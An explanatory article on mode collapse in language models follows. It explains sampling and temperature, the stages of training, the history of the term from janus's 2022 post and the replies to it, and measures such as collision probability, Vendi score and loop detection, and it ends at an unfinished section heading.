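# Mode collapse in preference-tuned language models: alike answers across samples and loops within one answer

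## How does a language model produce an answer, and in what two ways can it repeat itself?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At every step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given everything written so far, and a selection rule then picks one. The model may give nearly the same answer each time someone asks it the same open question. It may also get stuck repeating a phrase within a single answer until something stops it. People have used the name "mode collapse" for both kinds of repetition. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution.

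Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, print ten answers that one model gave to the prompt "Tell me a funny joke." Three are the joke about scientists who don't trust atoms because atoms make up everything, and four are about a chicken that went to a séance to get to the other side. The other three are about a toothless bear, a fish that hit a wall, and a chicken crossing a playground. The model was a version of the open model Mistral-12B that had been trained on example answers but not on people's preferences, so its answers show the repetition but not how preference training affects it. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, which did have preference training, by asking for a joke in a new conversation each time. About 90% of the jokes were the same 25.

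A model can also get stuck repeating itself within one answer. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, for long factual lists such as every episode of a television series. Several hundred tokens into its preliminary reasoning, a model could start repeating a fragment such as "S1E6: The Detail ... no." and continue until it hit the maximum length. When asked for the 88 constellations, one of the smaller models got the first 47 mostly right, then listed Volans for every entry from 48 to 88.

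### From token to answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The software first splits the prompt into tokens. From the whole sequence, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the software appends it to the sequence. The model computes new probabilities from the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches the operator's length limit.

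Each chosen token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so an early choice can determine much of what follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has written "Why don't scientists trust" and now gives "atoms" a probability of 0.9 and "stairs" 0.1. If it samples "atoms", the punch line about making up everything is almost certain. If it samples "stairs", it will give high probability to a different ending, such as stairs always being up to something. The model has no plan stored elsewhere that would return the text to the joke about atoms.

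The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the model opens with "Why don't scientists trust" half the time and, after that opening, finishes the atoms joke about 90% of the time, since the rest is nearly certain once "atoms" appears. The joke then has a probability of about 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. In this way, next-token probabilities imply a probability distribution over every complete answer the model could give, and each run of the model draws one answer from it.

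### Temperature, greedy decoding and entropy

Operators can adjust the probabilities before the draw, most often by changing the temperature, written $\tau$. Temperature raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one (Chen and Wang, 2026, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*). At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 2$ each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.949 and 0.316, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. The odds have fallen from 9:1 to 3:1.

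Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. By convention, a temperature of zero means that the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding produces "atoms" every time.

| Temperature | "atoms" | "stairs" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
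| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option is certain, low when few options are likely, and high when many are. With two options, it is at most one bit, the value for a fair coin. Neither high nor low entropy is good or bad in itself. A model completing "the capital of France is" should have low entropy, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) associates too much entropy with random, unhelpful responses.

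Temperature changes the gaps between the options' probabilities but never their order, and a moderate setting keeps a strong favorite far ahead. If the model had given "atoms" a probability of 0.999 and "stairs" 0.001, a temperature of 2 would still leave "atoms" with about 0.97.

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. The usual method is top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability and keeps a token only if the ones ranked above it add up to less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, both "atoms" and "stairs" are kept. With a threshold of 0.9, "stairs" is discarded because "atoms" alone already accounts for 0.9, so the sampler always picks "atoms". The result also depends on whether the sampler discards tokens before or after applying the temperature. Chen and Wang note that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, discards tokens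 first by default, while the widely used transformers library applies the temperature first. At temperature 2 and a threshold of 0.9, llama.cpp discards "stairs", but transformers keeps it because the temperature has already raised its probability to 0.25.

Under greedy decoding, ten identical requests should return ten identical answers from any model, even one that gave "atoms" a probability of 0.51 and "stairs" 0.49, so the sameness reflects the decoding setting. Measuring how varied a model's answers are requires sampling at a temperature above zero. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree", generally eight times each and in a fresh conversation every time. He requested a temperature of 1.0 throughout, but warns that not all commercial providers honour the request.

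### What each stage of training rewards

Sampling settings only reshape the probabilities the model produces. These probabilities come from training, which usually has four stages for a modern assistant. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers released the intermediate versions, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes what went into each.

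In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text (about 6 trillion tokens in the main phase for Olmo 3). The standard penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. If the same opening continues one way seven times in ten in the training text and another way three times in ten, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to match the spread of continuations in the text as well as to find the most common one. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. For example, it may well follow a question with more questions.

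Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate chosen example answers. As Klypa and Cherednichenko explain, the penalty is normally the same cross-entropy as before, but it counts only the answer's tokens, with the prompt as a fixed beginning. The examples may come from people or from other models. SFT for the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, used about 2.3 million worked chains of reasoning from two other models.

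Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that a judge prefers to the alternatives. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked. There are two main ways to use these comparisons.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences and to express them as a score for a whole answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.
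- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It works on the pairs themselves and makes the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one, taking the model from which tuning started as its baseline. The Think version of Olmo 3 went through DPO, on about 200,000 pairs.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so a language model trained only to maximise its score could drift into odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) for moving away from a reference model, normally the one from which tuning started. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much more probable the new model's answers are, on average, under the new model than under the reference model. A number β sets the penalty's weight, and a smaller β lets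 the model move further from the reference model to gain reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective as the reward minus β times this divergence.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program replaces the judge and gives a reward when, for instance, the final number in a mathematics problem is correct or code passes its tests. This stage is an important part of training reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their final answer. Olmo 3's training used about 105,000 prompts at this stage and no KL penalty. Not every model goes through all four stages in order. Some versions of Olmo 3 go directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

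### Across-sample collapse and looping

*Across-sample collapse* means that independent samples from one prompt are far more alike than responses from a stated reference, such as the base model or a group of human writers given the same task. Samples are independent when each is generated without access to the others. The reference is necessary because a question often calls for the same answer every time, as when it asks for the capital of France.

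This kind of collapse is a property of the distribution over whole answers, so no single answer can reveal it. *PRISM* (2026) describes it as an output distribution concentrated on a small set of familiar meanings. The atoms joke is a good joke, and someone who asks for one joke and gets that one cannot tell whether the model would have told it once in a thousand times or nine times in ten. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) makes the same observation about poems, which can look unique to each user while the model repeats itself at scale. According to the web essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, the loss of variety persists partly because it shows only across a whole body of outputs.

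Answers can be alike without matching word for word. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 4, prompted 100 times to write a short article about a well-known physicist, wrote about Stephen Hawking every time, though the wording may have varied. With reasoning models, researchers must also decide which part of the output to compare. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 completions per prompt and removed the chains of thought, comparing only the final answers.

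Similar answers across samples are easy to confuse with two other phenomena. The first is agreement between different models. The forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* shows OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all telling the atoms joke, but it gives only one answer from each, so it doesn't show how often any one of them would repeat the joke. The second is repetition in a list. Zhang and colleagues distinguish asking for a joke about coffee in many separate calls from asking for five jokes in one call, or for "another joke" later in the same conversation. Only separate calls give independent samples, because in a list the model has the first joke in its context when it writes the second and can avoid repeating it.

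*Looping* means that one completion repeats the same words, or the same step of reasoning, without moving on. A song's chorus and a table's recurring labels don't count, because the text around them advances. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) concentrates on the verbatim form, in which a model starts repeating stretches of text that are already in its context. Lazaridis and colleagues call this a "tight loop" when a short phrase recurs exactly, and use "soft loop" for a list whose numbering continues while its entries settle on one answer. They also describe a looser kind, "doom looping", in which a model returns to the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens, rephrasing it without resolving it.

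A loop occurs within one trajectory, the sequence of tokens produced in a single run. A reader can see it in that one output, and a simple program can find it if the repetition is verbatim. Another run from the same prompt may not loop. With its reasoning mode off, the small Gemma 4 model looped in seven of eight attempts at the constellations, but not in the eighth, which used the same prompt and settings with a different random seed. The ten joke answers contain no loop, since each one stops after its punch line. Listing Volans 41 times in one answer is a loop, whereas giving Volans as the answer in 41 separate conversations that each asked for a single constellation would be across-sample collapse.

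## Where does the term "mode collapse" come from, and what do people use it for?

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method of generating images that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture from either the training set or the generator and estimates the chance that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as real.

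Suppose the training set contains pictures of handwritten digits. The pictures fall into ten clusters, one for each digit. Each cluster is a mode, meaning a region where real pictures are common, and the half-formed shapes between clusters hardly ever occur. A good generator would cover all ten modes. But a basic discriminator evaluates one picture at a time, so a generator that draws only convincing 1s does well on every picture even though the other nine digits are missing. This failure to cover all the modes is called mode collapse. The discriminator may eventually start rejecting 1s, and the generator may then switch to 7s without ever covering the whole set.

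A GAN can collapse onto one kind of picture even when that kind is no more common than the others in its training data, as with ten equally common digits. It can also collapse onto what is typical. The forum post *You are not immune to mode collapse* describes early image generators as producing only the typical output of their training data, such as a house with a white picket fence.

Unlike GAN training, pretraining pushes a base language model to cover all the modes, so a collapse in the GAN sense has to come from later training. Collapse is also easier to inspect in a language model, because anyone with access to the model's next-token probabilities can look at it directly, whereas a GAN gives no probabilities for the pictures it produces.

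### The 2022 post

The term became popular for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post of 8 November 2022 by janus, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong who did the work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. janus compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. janus believed that this training was RLHF and put "due to RLHF" in the title.

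The first example was the question "Are bugs real?" At a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying, with slight variations, that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Its replies varied more than the post suggests. A commenter who reran the bare question found that the model began with "Yes" about 38% of the time and with "Bugs are real" another 12%. About 36% of the time, it began with the word that usually led to "There is no simple answer". Another commenter reproduced the 36% figure and said the post had suggested something closer to 90%.

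The random-number test gave stronger evidence. janus asked each model for a random integer between 0 and 100 and looked at the probability it gave each answer. An even spread over 101 integers would give each about 1%. The base model came fairly close to this but slightly favored 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. When janus reworded the request entirely, the favorite often changed, usually to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. It's hard to see why anyone would have rewarded the model for saying 97, so janus thought the bias was a side effect of training.

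People are bad at making up random numbers, so a model that imitates people ought to show some bias. janus therefore also asked the models to report the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 was biased toward the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, in which a program picks the number, the same model gave a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's. The model could still spread its probability across the numbers, but the ordinary question-and-answer format suppressed this ability.

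Raising the temperature didn't fix mode collapse when janus tried it on the question about bugs. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers changed little. At 1.9, they still followed the "no one answer" template but soon broke down into word salad. To see how this can happen, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

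| Temperature | Favorite token | Ten sensible alternatives, together | 50,000 nonsensical tokens, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

Each nonsensical token remains very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability exceeds that of the sensible alternatives long before the most likely token loses its lead. A single nonsensical token often ruins the text after it.

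janus had a further reason for thinking that text-davinci-002 was more than a base model at a low temperature. At temperature zero, janus took a finished answer to a version of the bugs question, changed some words in the middle, and let the model continue from there. One change inserted the claim that people believe in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model wrote a continuation that fitted the new words and then closed with exactly the same final sentence as before, about it being up to the individual to decide. *Mysteries of mode collapse* borrows the word "attractor" from the study of dynamical systems for an ending like this, to which the text returns after a disturbance. One of the edits did break the pattern and led the model to conclude that bugs are probably real. janus had found no comparable attractors in the base model even at low temperatures,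 though this was a handful of experiments by hand and not a systematic search.

The model also repeated a pattern on a prompt unlike anything OpenAI was likely to have trained it on. janus asked for a "greentext", a story told in short lines in the style of the message board 4chan, narrated by a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine had claimed was sentient. In sample after sample, the lawyer left just as the story got going. janus had at first suspected that text-davinci-002 had learned a stock reply to controversial questions, but the greentexts made that explanation look too narrow.

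### The wedding parties

The post's best-known case concerns another model, from an accident at OpenAI that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, described to janus. His team had trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text sounded. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model broke off, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

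In a comment under the post, Christiano explained why this model had one attractor for all prompts while text-davinci-002 had different ones for different prompts. The sentiment score depended only on how positive the continuation was, so a wedding could be the best continuation of any story. When the score instead measures how well an answer serves a request, the highest-scoring answer depends on the request.

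The case is an anecdote that janus retold from memory. OpenAI's team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction and, as far as Christiano knew, never investigated further. However, the case does involve a reward model and reinforcement learning, which turned out not to be true of text-davinci-002.

### The correction

On 19 November, eleven days after the post, janus announced that several credible sources had said OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Over several months, janus had attributed the model's oddities to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. janus added a correction to the top of the post and removed "due to RLHF" from the title, but did not change the rest of the text, which still attributes the oddities to RLHF throughout.

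OpenAI published a description of its models later that month. It had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored seven out of seven. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the later text-davinci-003.

FeedME uses human judgements only to choose which answers the model should imitate, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF might still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their narrowness by imitating them. OpenAI had not said how it trained them, so outsiders could not tell whether this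 had happened.

### The 2023 reply

In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested the connection between RLHF and mode collapse. It defined mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output distribution. It compared code-davinci-002 with the supervised fine-tuned text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Commenters identified code-davinci-002 as the base model of the other two.

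On janus's random-number prompt, the preference for 97 appeared in text-davinci-002 but not in the RLHF model. The reply then measured the entropy over the integers from 0 to 100 on four prompts, two from janus's post and two that imitated a Python session and a command line. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones. Four prompts for a single number are limited evidence for a general claim, and the Python and command-line prompts resemble the format in which janus had already found text-davinci-002 fairly random.

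The reply also included ten completions of the greentext from davinci, an untuned model, at a temperature of 0.3. In six, the lawyer left, as in janus's samples, so that ending may come more from the prompt than from the tuning. The low temperature weakens this comparison, though, because it makes any model's answers more alike. Three of the other four completions got stuck repeating a few lines. In one, the Google employee kept accusing the narrator of being "a slave to the status quo". The untuned model thus produced both similar endings across samples and loops within single samples.

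The reply suggests RLHF's KL penalty as an explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so one might expect RLHF to preserve more of the original entropy. This argument depends on how strong the penalty is, and one commenter recalled an Anthropic paper mentioning in passing that it might be irrelevant. The reply also cites contrary evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which came out after the reply's experiments. The report showed that the RLHF version's probabilities matched its actual accuracy less well than the base model's did, which the reply treats as a case of RLHF lowering entropy.

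The main objection in the comments was to the measurement. A commenter who had generated a lot of poetry with these models found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002, and both narrower than davinci, regardless of what the entropy graphs showed. The commenter suggested that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have several equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory. Similarly, the wedding-party model could have had many choices for each word and still always reached the same ending. If a story has ten points at which two wordings are equally likely, it has 1,024 versions, and all of them can end in a wedding.

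The commenter proposed comparing whole texts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so similar texts should lie close together. The reply's author had already tried this and given up because the method placed similar completions far apart. The author also said the reply was never meant to show that the mode-collapse results were wrong. The exchange established only that janus's best example came from a supervised model and did not carry over to the first RLHF model that anyone could test. Whether RLHF narrows whole answers was still open, because nobody in the exchange had measured it.

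### Should an assistant's answers vary at all?

In a comment under janus's original post, Christiano raised a more basic disagreement. A base model is supposed to reproduce the range of text that might follow a prompt, but people want an assistant to do what they ask as well as it can. Suppose a user asks about a claim that is 80% likely to be true, given the model's information. A model that samples from its beliefs would say "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the rest. Christiano argued that the intended behavior is to say "Probably" every time. On this view, the training was meant to produce much of what janus found.

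He made exceptions for users who choose a favorite from several drafts and for programs that generate many solutions to a problem and take a majority vote, because both benefit from variety. He thought the base model was better for people who just want text that could plausibly have come from the internet. He also expected that text-davinci-002 was not competent enough to say "Probably" reliably and would instead say "Yes" every time, so the user would lose the information about the other 20%.

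The argument works well for questions with a best answer, but badly for the random number, where a model that always gives its best answer has failed at the task. Christiano treated that case as a real limitation of the method. Requests for a joke or a story fall in between, since a stock joke can work well for one listener but still be a poor choice to tell everyone.

### Four current uses of the term

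A later reviewer of janus's post thought its biggest contribution was popularising "mode collapse" as a name for the phenomenon. People have since used the term for at least four things, which require different comparisons.

| What people call mode collapse | What one has to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low variety across samples | Many answers to the same prompt | The same 25 jokes making up about 90% of ChatGPT's 1,008 |
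| Low next-token entropy | The probabilities at one point in the text | A strong preference for 97 as a random integer |
| One persona or style | Answers to different prompts | Poems that rhyme whatever their subject |
| Looping | Earlier and later parts of one answer | Volans as the answer for 41 constellations in a row |

Research on preference-tuned models mostly uses the first sense, which corresponds to across-sample collapse. The random-number test fits both of the first two senses, because the whole answer is practically a single token. With longer answers, one sense can apply without the other, as the wedding stories suggest.

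The third sense is broader and covers similarities between answers to different requests. *Generative AI mode collapse* applies the term to the uniform tone known as "ChatGPTese", the recognizable look of images from Midjourney, and models that won't write unrhymed poetry. A hundred quite different poems about the sea, all in rhyming four-line stanzas, would count as collapse in style but much less so in content. The essay distinguishes this kind of collapse from the assistant persona that developers intend, so using the term requires deciding how much of a model's manner was intended.

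The essay also claims that tuned models give the same distribution at every temperature, which makes the setting useless. janus's experiment supports a weaker version of this claim. The output did change at a temperature of 1.9, but it turned into nonsense before it became more varied.

The fourth sense appears in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper uses the term for behaviors "ranging from explicit looping to gradual loss of diversity" and attributes them all to a model's internal activity becoming confined to a small region during generation. This collapse happens within one completion, so identifying it doesn't require a second sample or a base model for comparison. It can also happen without preference tuning, so davinci's looping greentexts would qualify. They would not qualify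 in the GAN sense, because a model that loops on a different phrase each time can still vary a great deal between samples.

janus's post had already touched on repetition within an answer. It noted that text-davinci-002 would often copy a passage from its prompt almost word for word when the context allowed it, and suggested that tuning sometimes strengthened a tendency to repeat that base models already had. But the post treated this as one of the circumstances in which collapse occurs, while the 2026 paper makes looping part of the definition. A claim that some method "reduces mode collapse" therefore means little until one knows which comparison its authors made.

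### Model collapse and entropy collapse

The similar-sounding term *model collapse* refers to a different problem, the degradation of models that train on text or images generated by earlier models. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs concern some unusual subject, and a second model trains on 1,000 of those outputs. The chance that none of the 1,000 mentions the subject is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model can't learn the subject, and neither can a third model that trains on the second's outputs. More rare cases disappear each time the process repeats.

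*You are not immune to mode collapse* combines mode collapse with model collapse. Its example is an image generator trained on 70% dogs and 30% cats, which becomes better at drawing dogs and so draws a dog whenever it is unsure. A second generator trained on the first one's pictures sees even more dogs. The first step resembles mode collapse because it depends on which outputs training rewards. The second step is model collapse, in which one model's output becomes another's training data. The first step can happen in a single model without the second.

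The two can also overlap in practice. Text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME, partly on answers from other models, and *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that ChatGPT's habits have spread to models without RLHF because so much training text now comes from ChatGPT. In both cases, the later model may inherit narrowness from an earlier one. But training on generated text does not by itself mean that a model has degraded. Developers do it routinely, for example when fine-tuning Olmo 3's Think version.

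*Entropy collapse* happens during reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well, which tends to concentrate probability on fewer options. If this happens too quickly, the attempts all come out alike and get the same score, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. Engineers therefore watch entropy during training and may add a reward for keeping it high. The terms overlap here too, since the 2023 reply recommends such a reward for "mode collapse" in standard reinforcement learning.

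When janus described text-davinci-002 to other people, some asked whether it was just entropy collapse. janus agreed that low entropy was characteristic of such models, but thought the attractors showed that there was more to it. Low entropy per token and a lack of variety across answers don't always occur together. The wedding stories may combine ordinary entropy with a single ending. A model could also have low entropy and still give varied answers. Suppose it picks evenly among 1,000 jokes with its first token and then recites the chosen joke with no further randomness. If the joke is 50 tokens long, entropy averages only about 0.2 bits per token, yet two users would get the same joke just once in 1,000 times.

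## How is each kind of repetition measured, and can a model have one without the other?

The chance that two users get the same joke, one in 1,000 for the model that picks evenly among 1,000 jokes, is itself a measure of variety. Researchers call it the collision probability, C. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, two independent samples are both $y$ with probability $p(y)^2$. Adding this up over every possible answer gives the chance that the two samples match:

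$$C = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

The inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of answers, or the number of equally likely answers that would produce matches just as often. It is 1,000 for the evenly chosen jokes and 1 for a model that always tells the same joke. Common answers dominate the figure, so a model that tells one joke 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100 more has an effective number of only about 1.2, even though it can tell 101 jokes.

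Nobody can list the probability of every complete answer, so researchers usually estimate C as the share of sampled pairs that match. The ten jokes that Klypa and Cherednichenko printed form 45 pairs. The four séance jokes make six matching pairs and the three atoms jokes make three, so C is about 9/45, or 0.2, which gives five effective jokes. This is only a rough estimate, since ten samples can miss any number of rarer jokes.

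Exact matching doesn't work for long answers, because two stories almost never agree word for word. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) therefore also uses a more general version of C, the expected similarity of two samples, where similarity is scored from 0 to 1 instead of as a match or no match. Dividing the model's C by the C of a target, such as a group of people answering the same question, gives the collision ratio, R. At R = 2, the model's answers match twice as often as the target's, so the model has half as many effective answers. At R = 1 the two are equally varied, and below 1 the model is more varied than the target.

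### Measures of similarity

The simplest alternative to C is to count n-grams, which are strings of n consecutive tokens or words, and calculate what share are distinct. This share tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur. Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected version that compares the number of distinct n-grams with the number that random drawing would produce. Both versions measure variety of wording, so they miss repeated content that is worded differently, such as several articles about Stephen Hawking.

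The commenter on the 2023 reply proposed comparing embeddings, which addresses this. The usual score is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers, and 0 means they all point the same way. The score can show that the articles share a subject, but it depends on which texts the embedding model places close together.

An average over pairs also hides how the answers group together. If 16 answers fall into two unrelated groups of eight, with identical answers inside each group, the average distance is 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs cross between the groups. Sixteen answers with a distance of 0.53 between every pair have the same average. The Vendi score distinguishes the two cases. It arranges the pairwise similarities in a table, computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues (which reflect how many independent directions the answers occupy), and converts the entropy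 into an effective number of dissimilar answers. The two groups of eight score 2, and the 16 equally spaced answers score about 7.7. The Vendi score still depends on the embeddings, and it can't exceed the number of samples.

Entailment-based scores use a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "The tax would help poor families" and "The tax would hurt poor families" share a topic and most of their wording, so an embedding may place them close together, but an entailment classifier should mark them as contradictory. However, a contradiction may be an error. When one version of Olmo 3 contradicted itself across samples on contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether it was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

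These scores can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think version of Olmo 3, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone could therefore use the first score to argue that tuning made the stories more varied, or the second to argue that it made them less varied.

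None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answers, and random nonsense would do well on most of them. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute the embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. If a model stops making a variety of mistakes, the first figure falls, but the second doesn't have to.

### One prompt or many

Variety among answers to one prompt differs from variety across prompts. Suppose a model has one fixed poem for each of ten subjects, such as the sea or mountains. Pooling its answers to the ten requests gives ten effective poems, but C is 1 for each request taken separately, because every user who asks for a sea poem gets the same one. To measure across-sample collapse, researchers have to compute C for each prompt before averaging.

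The opposite case is a model whose varied poems all rhyme. It may do well on each prompt and still have a uniform style. Karouzos and colleagues report that Robert Kirk and colleagues measured diversity both within and across prompts in 2024 and found that RLHF reduced both. Skobelev and colleagues add that the study found this reduction in summarization but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

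### Detecting loops

For loops, a common measure is the n-gram repetition rate within one answer:

$$\text{repetition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

A 1,000-token answer that consists of one ten-token sentence written 100 times contains 997 four-token strings, only ten of them distinct, so its repetition rate is 99%. If the model instead writes 900 tokens of fresh text and then repeats the sentence ten times before reaching the token limit, the rate is only about 9%, even though the model is just as stuck in a loop. Song lyrics with a long chorus could easily score higher without any such loop.

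In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if some 30-gram occurs in it at least 20 times. They lower the threshold to ten for models that don't reason at length, because those models write shorter answers. Ordinary repetition rarely reaches the threshold, and non-repetitive text before a loop doesn't lower the count.

The measured share of looping responses depends on how strict the test is. Pipis and colleagues also tried a looser test that counted any 10-gram that occurred ten times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, this raised QwQ-32B's share from 4% to 49%. When they read responses that only the looser test had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. With 60 occurrences required instead of 20, one model's share fell from 37% to 22%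 and another's from 30% to 27%. These two models swap places, although Pipis and colleagues describe the ordering of the models as unchanged.

A strict threshold can also miss loops of long passages when answers have a length limit. If the repeated unit is a ten-token sentence, a 30-token string can occur 20 times within 220 tokens. If the unit is a 300-token paragraph, 20 occurrences take more than 5,700 tokens, so an answer limited to 4,000 tokens could never fail the test.

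The more serious gap is that the test requires identical text. It would miss the list that gave Volans for constellations 48 to 88 if the entries were numbered, because every 30-token stretch would contain different numbers. A model can also restate the same step in new words. Pipis and colleagues gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, a puzzle in which letters form two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The model kept explaining this rule in slightly different words before it fell into a verbatim loop. If the model had reached its length limit while it was still rephrasing, the test would have counted the response as normal. On another problem, it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started over.

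One way to catch such cases is to measure progress instead of repetition. Pipis and colleagues cut off the puzzle answer where its final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from the small model and 50 from QwQ-32B, the larger model that had generated its training examples. They gave GPT-5 a list of insights that help solve the puzzle and asked whether each continuation contained at least one. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the larger model's continuations but in only one of the small model's. This method works for a puzzle with a known solution, but it's much harder to list in advance what would count as progress in a story.

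### Two models with opposite failures

Suppose Model A answers a request for a poem with one good poem 90% of the time and another good poem 10% of the time. The probability that two of its answers are identical, C, is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Model B picks one of 100 sentences at random and repeats it until it reaches the length limit. Its C is 100 × 0.01², or 0.01.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
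| Collision probability | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of answers | about 1.2 | 100 |
| Answers that loop | none | all |

A model can have either failure without the other. Model A has almost no variety across samples, but neither of its poems repeats itself. Every answer from Model B is a loop, but two users would get the same loop only once in 100 times. A third model could have both failures by repeating the same sentence over and over in every answer.

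The example also shows that an n-gram count over pooled answers mixes repetition inside each answer with repetition between answers. Suppose A's poems have 200 tokens each, B's answers have 1,000, and each of B's sentences has ten. In 16 samples from each model, roughly 12% of A's four-token strings would be distinct, compared with 1% of B's, so B would look far less varied than A.

### Collapsed compared with what?

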